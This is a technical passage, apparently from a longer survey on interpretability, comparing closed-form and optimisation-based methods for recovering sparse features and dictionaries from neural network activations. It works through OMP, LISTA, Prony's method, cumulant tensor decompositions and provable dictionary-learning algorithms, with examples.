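OMP fits the first argument badly because it has no objective for the code as a whole. Each of its steps does minimise something. Fitting a single feature aᵢ to the residual r leaves a squared error of

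‖r‖² − (aᵢ · r)²

so the feature with the largest reading in absolute value is the one that leaves the smallest error. The refit that follows is ordinary least squares. Both steps have explicit solutions, but a sequence of such steps need not end at the minimum of anything useful.

Leask and colleagues state an overall objective, which is to find the code with a given number of features that has the smallest reconstruction error, but matching pursuit only approximates the solution. A greedy solver can miss the best code, as OMP did in the example with "December" and "gift".

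If we fix k in advance, OMP runs for k rounds, each with one matrix multiplication, a comparison of the readings and one least-squares fit. We know the length of the computation before seeing the data, so OMP belongs to the third of the five classes, a fixed number of algebraic or spectral steps, as long as that class permits comparisons. Thresholding followed by least squares also needs comparisons. When the threshold keeps only the largest reading, this method is the same computation as one round of OMP. If we call that a formula, it would be odd to call 32 rounds of it optimisation.

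In practice, OMP often runs until the residual is small, so the number of rounds depends on the activation. That number can't exceed d, because each new direction is linearly independent of those already selected.

### Unrolled iteration

ISTA looks more like optimisation, since it approaches its minimum without generally reaching it. But if we stop it after a fixed number of steps, what remains is a finite formula. Two steps from a starting code of zero give

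x = soft(ηAᵀy + (I − ηAᵀA) soft(ηAᵀy, ηλ), ηλ)

where I is the identity matrix. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, pointed out that such an expression is also a neural network. Each layer multiplies the previous code by I − ηAᵀA, adds ηAᵀy and applies soft-thresholding. Running ISTA for ten steps and running this ten-layer network are the same computation.

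Gregor and LeCun then trained the matrices and thresholds by gradient descent, which produced LISTA. They used 10-by-10-pixel image patches, with a dictionary of 400 features in 100 dimensions, and took the target codes from a conventional solver. A trained one-pass encoder with soft-thresholding had a squared error of 4.82 in predicting these codes. LISTA's error was 2.45 after one iteration and 1.62 after seven. FISTA, which uses no trained parameters, had an error of 22 after one iteration and needed 35 iterations to match LISTA's error after one.

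They attribute the advantage over the one-pass encoder to competition between features. Suppose the dictionary contains two filters for edges at nearly the same angle. An edge that matches the first also gives a high reading for the second, so a one-pass encoder activates both. With a further step, the first filter's reading can reduce the second's.

Gregor and LeCun note that one could skip training by keeping ISTA's own matrices and stopping early, although nothing then guarantees the best approximation for that number of operations. The 32-feature example from the previous section needed 24 steps to remove the last wrong feature, so a formula with 24 nested soft-thresholdings finds the support of that activation. Another activation might need more.

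Later versions of LISTA are even harder to label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA*, describe a variant called ALISTA, which computes its weight matrix W from the dictionary and trains only the step sizes and thresholds. W minimises the sum of the squared entries of WᵀA, subject to wᵢ · aᵢ = 1 for every feature. This is an optimisation problem, but if the feature directions span the activation space, setting its derivatives to zero gives an explicit solution:

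wᵢ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ / (aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ)

These are the rows of the minimum-norm decoder, rescaled so that each feature has a reading of 1 when it is active alone at strength 1.

In their variant HyperLISTA, Chen and colleagues also compute the step sizes and thresholds "in closed forms". Each threshold, for example, is a constant times the sum of absolute values of the minimum-norm code for the current residual. Only three constants are left to tune on data, and tuning them doesn't require gradient descent. But the method still involves optimisation, because the weight matrix comes from a different minimisation, which they solve iteratively. They report that HyperLISTA performs almost as well as the best trained versions on data like the training data, and better when the sparsity or the sizes of the values change.

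### The explicit formula for a known support and signs

Basis pursuit's relative, the L1-penalised problem, has an explicit solution once we know which features are active and whether each value is positive or negative. Let S be the support, and let s list the signs as 1 or −1. On the support, the derivative of the objective must be zero, so

A_Sᵀ(y − A_S x_S) = λs

and if the columns of A_S are linearly independent, solving for the values gives

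x_S = (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹(A_Sᵀy − λs)

This is the least-squares formula with a correction for the penalty. *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path* (Mairal and Yu, 2012) also gives the test for whether S and s were right. The values must have the signs in s, and the residual's inner product with each feature outside S must be at most λ in absolute value.

In the 32-feature example, the activation is e₁ − 0.1h₁. With S containing e₁ and h₁, s = (1, −1) and λ = 0.03, the formula gives coefficients of 0.96 and −0.06, which ISTA only approaches. The residual is 0.04(e₁ − h₁), and its readings for the other 30 features are all 0.01 in absolute value. This is below λ, so these coefficients are the minimum, and we have confirmed this without iteration.

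The only difficulty is therefore choosing the support and the signs. The same is true of OMP and of thresholding followed by least squares, which both end with a linear formula for the values. The methods differ in the rules they use to select features, and the labels "closed form" and "optimisation" describe those rules.

### Following the path of solutions

Path-following, the homotopy algorithm described in the previous section, finds the support exactly in finitely many steps, none of which involves a limit or a stopping tolerance. It starts with λ so large that the best code is zero, then lowers λ. By the formula above, the code changes linearly with λ until a feature enters or leaves the support, and solving a linear equation gives the λ at which this next happens. In the example, e₁ enters at λ = 0.975 and h₁ at λ = 0.075. From there their values are 1 − 4λ/3 and −0.1 + 4λ/3, which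 reach the true code as λ goes to zero.

But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of features. Mairal and Yu prove that in the worst case the path has exactly (3ᵐ + 1)/2 linear segments for m features, so it passes through about half of all possible sign patterns. They built an example with 11 features and 88,574 segments. Its matrix is square and invertible, so the path can be this long even without superposition.

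As with the hardness results, the worst case is unlikely in practice. On two real datasets, Mairal and Yu found paths of 517 segments for 500 variables and 2,561 segments for 3,289 variables, although they had to stop the second path early for numerical reasons. Li and Singer (2018) prove in *The Well Tempered Lasso* that a tiny amount of noise in the data makes the path's length polynomial. Approximation also shortens the path. In the 11-feature example, 146 segments are enough to keep the objective within 1% of its minimum.

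A convex solver can also approximate the solution for a single λ directly, in polynomial time. In the worst case, the method that uses exact algebraic steps is therefore exponentially slower than the convex solver.

### Prony's method

Prony's method, which Baron de Prony developed in 1795, recovers sparse codes without any objective, but only for special dictionaries. Assign to each feature j the number uⱼ = e^(2πij/m), where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are m evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. Each feature's direction consists of the powers of its number,

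aⱼ = (1, uⱼ, uⱼ², …, uⱼ^(d−1))

apart from a factor of 1/√d that gives it length one and that we can leave out here. These are Fourier directions, each a pure frequency. There can be any number of them, so m can be far greater than d. Any d of them are linearly independent, so codes with up to d/2 active features are unique. When m is much larger than d, neighbouring directions are almost parallel, and the coherence guarantee for OMP and basis pursuit covers only one active feature.

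With one active feature of value b, the first two entries of the activation are y₀ = b and y₁ = bu. Dividing the second by the first gives u, which identifies the feature.

With two active features, the entries are yₙ = buⁿ + cvⁿ. Consider the polynomial whose roots are u and v:

(z − u)(z − v) = z² + pz + q

Because it is zero at both u and v, the combination yₙ₊₂ + pyₙ₊₁ + qyₙ is zero for every n. Four entries therefore give two linear equations for p and q:

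y₂ + py₁ + qy₀ = 0

y₃ + py₂ + qy₁ = 0

Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 3, 1). The equations become 3 + p + 3q = 0 and 1 + 3p + q = 0, so p = 0 and q = −1. The polynomial is z² − 1, with roots 1 and −1. The values satisfy b + c = 3 and b − c = 1, so b = 2 and c = 1. If there were 1,000 features in these four dimensions, the calculation would have identified the right pair among 499,500 possible pairs.

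In general, 2k entries determine a code with k active features. Recovering the code involves solving k linear equations, finding the roots of a polynomial of degree k, and solving k more linear equations for the values. For k of five or more, the roots have no general formula in radicals. However, they must be among the m known points, so one can test each point, as Dragotti and Lu (2013) observe in *On Sparse Representation in Fourier and Local Bases*. The method then needs only arithmetic and comparisons.

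Dragotti and Lu extend the method to dictionaries that combine N Fourier directions with the N coordinate vectors, much like the 32-feature dictionary with its Hadamard columns. Each active coordinate vector changes only one entry of the activation. If the number of active Fourier directions times the number of active coordinate vectors is below N/2, some run of consecutive entries is unaffected by the coordinate vectors and long enough for Prony's method. Their algorithm, ProSparse, tries every run, subtracts the Fourier part it finds and checks whether the remainder is sparse.

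ProSparse takes on the order of N³ operations and recovers every code within the general uniqueness limit for these dictionaries. Basis pursuit misses some of them. With N = 128, Dragotti and Lu constructed an activation from eight Fourier directions and three coordinate vectors. ProSparse recovered the code exactly, but basis pursuit found none of the eight Fourier directions.

This success depends entirely on the dictionary's structure. Dragotti and Lu show that the method still works after any invertible linear map, as long as the map is known, but there is no general reason to expect a network's feature directions to be Fourier directions transformed in this way.

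Noise also limits the method. Finding p and q requires dividing by y₁² − y₀y₂, which equals −bc(u − v)². The absolute value of this divisor is 8 in the example, but about 0.00008 for two neighbouring features out of 1,000 with the same values of 2 and 1, so even slight noise can ruin the answer. According to *Sparse Recovery for Orthogonal Polynomial Transforms* (2019), general versions of the method require exactly sparse codes and are usually not robust to noise.

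Much of this sensitivity comes from the problem itself. Katz, Diab and Batenkov (2023), in *On the accuracy of Prony's method for recovery of exponential sums*, prove that with a fixed range of measurements and small enough noise, the worst-case error of Prony's method grows no faster than that of the best possible method as frequencies approach each other. The error in the values of two frequencies a distance δ apart grows as 1/δ³, so halving δ makes it about eight times larger. The classical method's own weakness is that it can't use additional measurements to average out noise.

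### What depends on the label

Under the five-class scheme, OMP with a fixed k, truncated ISTA and Prony's method on a known grid of frequencies all use a fixed number of algebraic steps, while a convex solver for basis pursuit iterates towards a proven global optimum. This division seems the fairest, but someone who cares mainly about reproducibility could reasonably group all four methods together.

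Whether recovery from a known dictionary needs optimisation depends on how greedy and convex solvers are classified. If both count as optimisation, it is generally needed for codes that neither one-pass decoding nor thresholding can recover, except with Fourier-type dictionaries. If OMP counts as a closed form, optimisation is unnecessary wherever OMP's guarantees hold. A decoder described as "closed-form" or "optimisation-free" may therefore fit that description under only one of these conventions.

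Whether greedy and convex solvers are called closed-form methods or optimisation, they don't need gradient descent on learned parameters, so features in superposition can be decoded without a trained network. The label also doesn't affect how many dimensions each method needs or the conditions under which its answer is correct.

Even if OMP counts as a closed-form method, it takes about 32 times as many operations as a one-pass encoder to select 32 features.

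All these methods also require a dictionary, and the terminology for how to obtain one is just as unsettled. Leask and colleagues build theirs by a deterministic rule, adding any activation that the existing dictionary reconstructs too poorly. This step uses no gradient descent, but they still call it training.

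## Finding an unknown dictionary from moments and eigenvectors

Matrix algebra and eigenvectors can find far more than d feature directions from averages of products of three or more coordinates. This contradicts a premise of the argument for optimisation, that closed-form decompositions are linear or return at most d directions. The premise is true of principal component analysis, which uses only averages of products of two coordinates, and these contain less information. The methods that use products of three or more coordinates assume that features are nearly independent, and they need a lot of memory and data.

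### When activations determine the dictionary

A method can recover the dictionary only if the activations determine it. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that exactly sparse activations can determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns. This ambiguity is harmless, because reordering the columns only relabels the features, and doubling a direction while halving its values gives the same activations.

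The proof is short when each input has one active feature, because every activation then lies on the line through one feature direction. If another dictionary with m columns can explain one activation from each of the m lines using a single column each time, it must have exactly one column on each line, so it is the same dictionary. With two active features, the activations from each pair fill a plane, and the plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in the line of feature 1. Hillar and Sommer extend this reasoning to any number k of active features. They assume that spark(A) > 2k, which also makes codes unique when the dictionary is known, and that the data include enough activations from every possible support.

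The hexagon of colour mixtures, which two dictionaries explained equally well, violates the spark condition. With two active features, the condition requires a spark greater than 4, but the three colours have a spark of 3.

For random feature values, k + 1 activations from each support are enough, or 1,488 activations in total for 32 features with 2 active. For 16,384 features with 32 active, there are about 10⁹⁹ supports, so no dataset could meet the requirement. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds in computer experiments with much less data than their theorems require. They don't prove any results for noisy activations.

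When the theorem applies, any k-sparse codes and dictionary that reproduce all the activations are the true ones, whether they came from gradient descent or from a formula. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also consider dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that the true dictionary keeps sparse codes well apart and that every set of k features occurs with sufficiently varied values. Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary needs at least k active features on some input, and one with fewer than m features needs at least 2k.

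### Why the covariance is not enough

The covariance matrix contains the average product of every pair of coordinates, after one subtracts the mean activation. Since y = Ax,

Cov(y) = A Cov(x) Aᵀ

Principal component analysis returns at most d eigenvectors of this matrix, all perpendicular to each other. In superposition, it therefore misses at least m − d features, and usually all of them.

If the three colours are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance is proportional to AAᵀ, which is 3/2 times the identity matrix. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector, so the covariance contains no information about the colours. The same happens with any tight frame, including the 32-feature dictionary of coordinate vectors and Hadamard columns.

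Unequal variances don't solve the problem. If red, green and blue have variances of 3, 2 and 1, the eigenvectors lie at −15 and 75 degrees from red, each 15 degrees from the nearest line through a colour. These eigenvectors come from the exact covariance, so more data would not bring them closer to the colours.

*Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (Goyal, Vempala and Xiao, 2013) shows that principal component analysis can fail even without superposition. If points fill a rotated box with sides of different lengths, the eigenvectors of the covariance are the axes of the box, but this is no longer true if a linear map has skewed the box. One can still use the covariance to rescale the data until its variance is the same in every direction, but after that the eigenvectors contain no further information.

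Peng and colleagues compared principal components with sparse autoencoder features on the outputs of two large text-embedding models. Between pairs of five text datasets, the sparse autoencoders shared 26% to 59% of their features. Most pairs shared no principal components, and none shared more than 15%. Principal components that change this much with the dataset are poor candidates for a fixed dictionary inside the model, although agreement across datasets wouldn't prove that a feature is real.

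### Higher-order cumulants

Cumulants are moments with corrections that make them add up over independent variables. For a variable x with mean zero, the third cumulant is E[x³] and the fourth is E[x⁴] − 3E[x²]². All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a Gaussian variable. A feature that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a fourth cumulant of

p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p))

which is close to p when the feature is rare. The third cumulant is also close to p. Rare features are therefore strongly non-Gaussian, although the fourth cumulant happens to vanish when p is about 0.21.

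If the features are independent, the fourth cumulant of the activations along a direction u is the sum of κᵢ(u · aᵢ)⁴ over all features, where κᵢ is the fourth cumulant of feature i. The coefficients of this polynomial form a four-dimensional array, or fourth-order tensor:

T = κ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + κₘ aₘ⊗aₘ⊗aₘ⊗aₘ

Each entry of a⊗a⊗a⊗a is a product of four coordinates of a. One can estimate T from activations alone, then find the dictionary by splitting T into its m terms of this form.

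In superposition, each activation provides fewer equations than there are unknown feature values. De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, point out that there can still be more equations than unknowns for the dictionary itself. At the width of GPT-2 small, 768 dimensions, the fourth-order cumulant tensor has about 15 billion distinct entries, whereas a dictionary of 16,384 features has only 12.6 million coordinates. De Lathauwer and colleagues therefore estimate the dictionary first and leave the feature values to a separate method, such as linear programming.

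The order of cumulant needed depends on the dictionary. Suppose the three colours are independent and have the same distribution. The second and fourth cumulants along a direction at angle θ from red are the same for every θ, so even the fourth-order tensor contains no information about the colours' directions. The third cumulant is proportional to cos 3θ. For rare features, it is largest at red, green and blue, and most negative at cyan, magenta and yellow. The hexagon data could not separate these two sets of colours, but in that data exactly two colours were always active, so their values were not independent.

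Goyal and colleagues note that independent, non-Gaussian features determine the dictionary whenever no two of its directions are parallel. This condition on the dictionary is much weaker than spark(A) > 2k, and the result holds even if the codes aren't sparse, but it requires the features to be independent.

### Jennrich's algorithm

The basic method for splitting such a tensor is usually called Jennrich's algorithm, though Goyal and colleagues credit it essentially to Leurgans and co-authors. It needs only a third-order tensor, the sum of κᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ, where κᵢ is now the third cumulant.

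1. Choose two random vectors u and v. Multiply the tensor by u along one of its three axes and add up, which leaves the d by d matrix M_u = Σ κᵢ(u · aᵢ)aᵢaᵢᵀ. Do the same with v to get M_v.
2. Multiply M_u by the pseudoinverse of M_v.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of the product that have non-zero eigenvalues. They are the feature directions.

To see why, write M_u = A D_u Aᵀ, where D_u is a diagonal matrix with entries κᵢ(u · aᵢ), and M_v = A D_v Aᵀ. If the columns of A are linearly independent, the product is

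M_u M_v⁺ = A (D_u D_v⁻¹) A⁺

where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. Since A⁺A is the identity, multiplying this matrix by aᵢ returns aᵢ times (u · aᵢ)/(v · aᵢ). For random u and v these ratios all differ, so each eigenvector corresponds to a single feature.

For example, the directions (1, 0) and (3/5, 4/5) have a dot product of 0.6. If both have a third cumulant of 1, then for u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), the matrix M_u has rows (1.216, 0.288) and (0.288, 0.384), and M_v has rows (1.504, 0.672) and (0.672, 0.896). The product M_u M_v⁻¹ has rows (1, −3/7) and (0, 3/7), and its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (3, 4), which are the two original directions up to scale. Because the product isn't symmetric, its eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular, unlike those of a covariance matrix.

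The algorithm uses a fixed number of algebraic or spectral steps, with no learning rate, starting guess or objective. But a d by d matrix has at most d independent eigenvectors, and the derivation requires independent columns, so the algorithm works only without superposition. For the three colours, choosing u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) produces a matrix that rotates the plane by 90 degrees, so it has no real eigenvectors. The third-order tensor contains the three directions, but this algorithm can't extract them.

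### Treating pairs of coordinates as vectors

Applying the same idea to products of coordinates raises the limit. Let bᵢ = aᵢ⊗aᵢ, the list of all products of two coordinates of aᵢ. The order of the two coordinates doesn't change their product, so these vectors lie in a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. For d = 768, up to 295,296 of the bᵢ can therefore be linearly independent, compared with at most 768 of the aᵢ. Goyal and colleagues note that this independence holds with probability 1 for randomly chosen directions and is easy to check, unlike the spark or the restricted isometry property.

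Arranging the fourth-order tensor as a matrix M, with one row and one column for each pair of coordinates, gives M = Σ κᵢ bᵢbᵢᵀ. Its eigenvectors span the same space as the bᵢ but are perpendicular, whereas two of the bᵢ have inner product (aᵢ · aⱼ)², which is generally not zero. The eigenvectors are therefore mixtures of the bᵢ, and separating the bᵢ requires further information.

FOOBI, the method of De Lathauwer and colleagues, uses the fact that each bᵢ becomes a matrix of rank one, aᵢaᵢᵀ, when one arranges it as a square. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) describes the method in three parts: find the span of the bᵢ, find the bᵢ within it, and compute the aᵢ from them. The second part is the difficult one. For the two directions in the example above,

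det(s a₁a₁ᵀ + t a₂a₂ᵀ) = 0.64st

so a mixture has rank one only if s or t is zero. In more dimensions, a matrix has rank at most one if the determinants of all its 2 by 2 submatrices vanish. Each determinant gives a quadratic equation in the m coefficients of the mixture. FOOBI treats every product of two coefficients as a separate unknown, which turns the quadratic equations into linear ones. If there are enough of them, the solutions are exactly the combinations of m known patterns, one for each feature, and a simultaneous diagonalisation, a relative of Jennrich's algorithm, separates the patterns.

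Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Computing linear sections of varieties*, found an error in the original analysis of FOOBI and gave a new proof that covers fewer features. Finding rank-one matrices in a given space is NP-hard in the worst case, but their generalised algorithm runs in polynomial time and, if the number of directions is not too large, succeeds for almost all choices of them. When it succeeds, it also certifies that the space contains no other rank-one matrices. For cumulants, the proven limit is d(d − 1)/6 features.

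The true limit is probably higher. Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025), in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, prove that the linear equations can't isolate the features when m is above roughly d²/√6, because there are then too many unknowns for the number of equations. They conjecture that the algorithm works up to that point. In noise-free tests on small random problems of this kind, the algorithm recovered every direction almost to machine precision within the conjectured limit, but the worst errors were large one feature beyond it.

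Goyal and colleagues separate the bᵢ by obtaining a second matrix, as Jennrich's algorithm does. They take the fourth derivatives of the logarithm of the Fourier transform of the activations' distribution. These are the fourth cumulants at zero, and at any other point they form a tensor with the same directions but different weights. Two random points therefore give two matrices, M₁ = B W₁ Bᵀ and M₂ = B W₂ Bᵀ, where the columns of B are the bᵢ and W₁ and W₂ are diagonal. The eigenvectors of M₁M₂⁺ are the bᵢ. Arranging each bᵢ as a square matrix and taking its best rank-one approximation gives aᵢ.

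This method, Fourier PCA, can handle up to d(d + 1)/2 features. It can also recover the three colours from fourth derivatives, because derivatives away from zero depend on higher cumulants as well as the fourth. The colours' fourth cumulants alone are not enough to identify them. FOOBI can't recover the colours because the three bᵢ span the space of symmetric 2 by 2 matrices, so every symmetric rank-one matrix fits equally well.

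The table gives the sizes for d = 768. The entry counts for the fourth-order methods use the space of distinct pairs.

| Method | Entries in each matrix or tensor | Limit on the number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 589,824 | 768, and only if they are perpendicular |
| Jennrich's algorithm, third order | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 768 |
| FOOBI | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 98,176 proven, about 240,800 conjectured |
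| Fourier PCA, fourth order | 8.7 × 10¹⁰, for two matrices | 295,296 |

Closed-form decompositions can therefore return more than d directions. FOOBI and Fourier PCA can return more than a hundred times as many directions as there are dimensions, at least when the exact tensors are available.

### Memory, data and noise

At four bytes per entry, a matrix with 8.7 × 10¹⁰ entries needs about 350 gigabytes. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for the same layer has about 25 million parameters, or 0.1 gigabytes. For a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the matrix grows to 7 × 10¹³ entries and about 280 terabytes.

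The power method and its relatives don't require storing the whole matrix, because they only multiply it by vectors, and these products can be computed by averaging over activations. Storing 16,384 eigenvectors of length 295,296 takes about 19 gigabytes, and Fourier PCA could then work with two matrices of 16,384 by 16,384. FOOBI's linear equations are a bigger obstacle, because with 16,384 features they have about 134 million unknowns, one for each product of coefficients.

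Third-order tensors take much less compute and memory, and rare features have nonzero third cumulants. But efficient algorithms for these tensors can recover fewer features. Dastidar and colleagues report that the best result for generic directions approaches 2d features, or about 1,500 here. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) describes methods that reach roughly d^1.5 features, or about 21,000, when the directions are random.

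The cumulants also have to be estimated from a finite sample. Goyal and colleagues prove that a number of samples polynomial in mʳ is enough, where r is at least 5 for fourth-order tensors. With 16,384 features, m⁵ alone is about 10²¹. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of samples needed, and a rough calculation for a favourable case gives a much smaller number.

Suppose 16,384 independent on/off features have random directions in 768 dimensions, and 32 are active on average, so that each has p = 1/512. In the pair space, the other features act approximately like Gaussian noise with variance 2(k/d)², about 0.0035, in every direction. Each feature adds a variance of about p along its own bᵢ. By a standard result on large random matrices, an eigenvector starts to align with such a direction once the number of samples exceeds about

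295,296 × (0.0035/p)²

which is some 930,000 activations. That is a modest dataset, though accurate directions would need more. But a feature that is active once in a million inputs would need about 3.6 trillion activations under the same conditions. Elhage and colleagues expected many features of language to be at least that rare.

Published tests of FOOBI are far smaller. De Lathauwer and colleagues simulated four sensors receiving five or six signals, with up to 5,000 samples. FOOBI was more accurate than a sixth-order method when the directions were well separated, and it needed about 40 times less computation. The sixth-order method was more reliable when two directions nearly coincided. Their largest simulation had 25 signals in 18 dimensions, but they added noise directly to the exact cumulants, so it did not test estimating cumulants from samples. All of these cases had fewer than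 two features per dimension, compared with about 21 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

Gaussian noise in the activations has no cumulants beyond the second, so with enough data it drops out of the fourth-order tensor. Other departures from a sparse linear mixture, such as a quantity that varies along a curve, change the tensor in ways that averaging can't remove. According to *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, variants of FOOBI tolerate small errors when the directions include a little randomness, but the tolerance shrinks as the problem grows.

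*Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (2016) made FOOBI robust to noise by replacing its key step with a hierarchy of convex programs, which requires optimisation. *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (2022) adapted that analysis into a method built from spectral steps, so robustness to noise does not require a convex solver.

### Features that occur together

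The assumption of independent features is harder to satisfy than the memory requirements. Goyal and colleagues relax it slightly, since a fourth-order method only needs the features within each group of four to be independent. Concepts in text often violate even this weaker assumption. For example, "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together. Features are also dependent in the hierarchies that Peng and colleagues consider, where a parent feature is active whenever its child is.

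Suppose "animal" has direction a₁ and "dog" has direction a₂, both are either 0 or 1, and "dog" is never active without "animal". An input then contains a₁, a₁ + a₂ or neither. If both cases are rare, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the fourth-order tensor is approximately

p₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + p₂ (a₁ + a₂)⊗(a₁ + a₂)⊗(a₁ + a₂)⊗(a₁ + a₂)

A perfect decomposition of this tensor returns a₁ and a₁ + a₂. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, the direction it returns for dogs is 45 degrees away from a₂. With "Christmas" and "December", which also occur separately, it would return three directions, one for each word alone and one for the two together.

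A sparsity penalty can favour the same mistake, because with a₁ and a₁ + a₂ as the dictionary, an input about a dog needs one active feature instead of two. Peng and colleagues argue that larger sparse autoencoders with suitably chosen sparsity should recover both parent and child features, and they found evidence of this in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species.

Shi and colleagues sort the methods for recovering features from trained networks into four families: supervised probes, sparse dictionaries, replacements for parts of the network, and decompositions of its weights. They don't include tensor decomposition of activation cumulants. Barin-Pacela and colleagues mention overcomplete independent component analysis as related work and observe that it typically relies on independence rather than sparsity. Some spectral algorithms, such as SPORADIC, do rely on sparsity.

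## Dictionary-learning algorithms with proven guarantees

Tensor methods require nearly independent features but don't use sparsity. Other algorithms rely on sparsity and provably find the true dictionary in polynomial time or close to it. They avoid the NP-hard cases by assuming that activations come from a random model. This model typically has well-spread feature directions, features that are all about equally common, and positive and negative values that are equally likely. Some of these algorithms don't use gradient descent.

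The papers usually call a dictionary μ-incoherent if no two directions overlap by more than μ/√d. The conditions below are restated so that μ is the coherence itself.

### Linear programs for square dictionaries

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed was the first efficient dictionary-learning algorithm with a proven recovery guarantee. The guarantee covers only noise-free activations without superposition, where m = d and the dictionary A is invertible.

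Let the columns of Y be the activations, so that Y = AX and row i of X lists the values of feature i on every input. Because the dictionary A is invertible, the rows of Y span the same space as the rows of X. With high probability, the sparsest non-zero vectors in that space are the rows of X. This is because two features are seldom active on the same inputs, so a mixture of their rows has more non-zero entries than either row alone. On the order of d log d activations are enough for this to hold, far fewer than it would take to include every possible support, as some theorems require.

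To find one of these rows, the algorithm picks an activation r and solves a linear program:

minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to r · w = 1

In terms of z = Aᵀw and the code b of the activation r, the program minimises ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to b · z = 1. If ‖zᵀX‖₁ were exactly proportional to ‖z‖₁ and b were (2, 1, 0, …, 0), putting all the weight on the first feature would give ‖z‖₁ = 1/2, and putting it all on the second would give ‖z‖₁ = 1. The program would therefore return the row of X for the strongest feature in r. The proportionality is only approximate, so b has to be sparse and its largest entry has to be clearly larger than the others. A refinement uses the sum of two activations as r, because a feature present in both can have about twice its usual value in the sum.

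The refined version recovers all the directions and codes with high probability for k up to the order of √d, given on the order of d² log² d activations. Spielman and colleagues also prove that the method fails once k exceeds the order of √(d log d), because spreading the weight over all the features in r then gives a lower objective value than using one. In simulations, they compared the method with K-SVD, a popular method that alternates between estimating codes and updating directions. K-SVD sometimes got stuck in a local optimum even on fairly sparse problems, despite five random restarts.

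This method can't handle superposition. For wᵀY to equal the row of feature i, w must have an inner product of 1 with aᵢ and 0 with every other direction. Such a w would be an exact linear decoder for that feature, and most features don't have one when m exceeds d.

### Grouping activations that share a feature

In dictionary learning, the dictionary and the codes are both unknown, and finding each seems to require the other. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, avoid this problem by first working out which activations share a feature, which they can do without knowing the dictionary or the codes.

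Their overlap test takes the inner product of two activations:

y · y′ = Σ xₚx′_q (aₚ · a_q)

where p runs over the features active in y and q over those in y′. Suppose all active values are 1 or −1. If the two activations share exactly one feature, that feature contributes 1 or −1, and all the other terms are interference. If they share none, the whole sum is interference, and it can't exceed k²μ in size. An inner product above 1/2 in absolute value therefore proves that they overlap whenever k²μ is below 1/2. In 4,096 dimensions with μ = 1/64, that covers up to five active features.

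With random signs, the interference mostly cancels, leaving about k/√d for well-spread directions. The test is usually right with ten active features, where the interference is about 0.16, but becomes unreliable with 32, where it is 0.5. The proof covers k up to the order of 1/(μ log d), which is within a logarithmic factor of the coherence guarantee for a known dictionary.

The algorithm then builds a graph with activations as vertices and an edge between each pair that passes the test. An activation with k features belongs to k overlapping groups, so looking for separate clusters isn't enough. If y₁ is joined to y₂ and y₃, for instance, all three may share one feature, or y₁ may share a different feature with each.

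Counting the common neighbours of three activations shows whether they share a feature. If they do, a fourth activation is joined to all three with probability at least k/(2m), or about 1 in 3,300 for m = 16,384 features with k = 10 active. If y₁ instead shares one feature with y₂ and another with y₃, that probability is at most about 1 in 44,000. The gap closes as k grows, because the chance that a fourth activation shares a different feature with each of the three grows as k⁶/m³. This stays below k/m only if k is below about m^(2/5), which is 48 here. Tests on larger sets of activations raise the limit on k to nearly √m.

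Once the algorithm has found all activations with feature i, it can estimate aᵢ by averaging them. It first uses the signs of their inner products to separate positive from negative values, which would otherwise cancel. The other features average out because their values have mean zero. Alternatively, the leading singular vector of the group approximates aᵢ.

Up to this point, the method consists of inner products, counts and averages, or a singular-vector computation. It therefore has a fixed number of algebraic or spectral steps and does not minimise an objective for the dictionary as a whole. A final alternating procedure then improves the accuracy, with an error that shrinks geometrically.

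### A spectral start followed by descent

In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) noted that simple descent heuristics far outperformed the algorithms with proven guarantees of the time in speed, data requirements and quality. They set out to prove that such a heuristic works.

Their algorithm needs a rough estimate of the dictionary. To get one, it weights every activation by its inner products with two chosen activations, then computes the leading singular vector of the weighted covariance. When the two chosen activations share exactly one feature, this vector is close to that feature's direction. The descent then repeats two steps:

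1. Decode every activation by computing Aᵀy with the current estimate of A, and set the small entries to zero.
2. Add to A a small multiple of the average of (y − Ax) sign(x)ᵀ.

The decoder is a one-pass encoder that uses the dictionary's directions as its weights. The update is the gradient step for squared reconstruction error, except that it uses the signs of the codes instead of their values. Training a sparse autoencoder uses much the same operations.

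If every estimated direction has an error of at most order 1/log d, the decoder recovers the correct supports and signs with very high probability. Each update then moves the estimate of aᵢ almost directly towards aᵢ, with a bias of order k/d. The errors shrink geometrically until they reach about √(k/d), or 0.05 for ten active features in 4,096 dimensions. A modified update removes nearly all of the remaining error.

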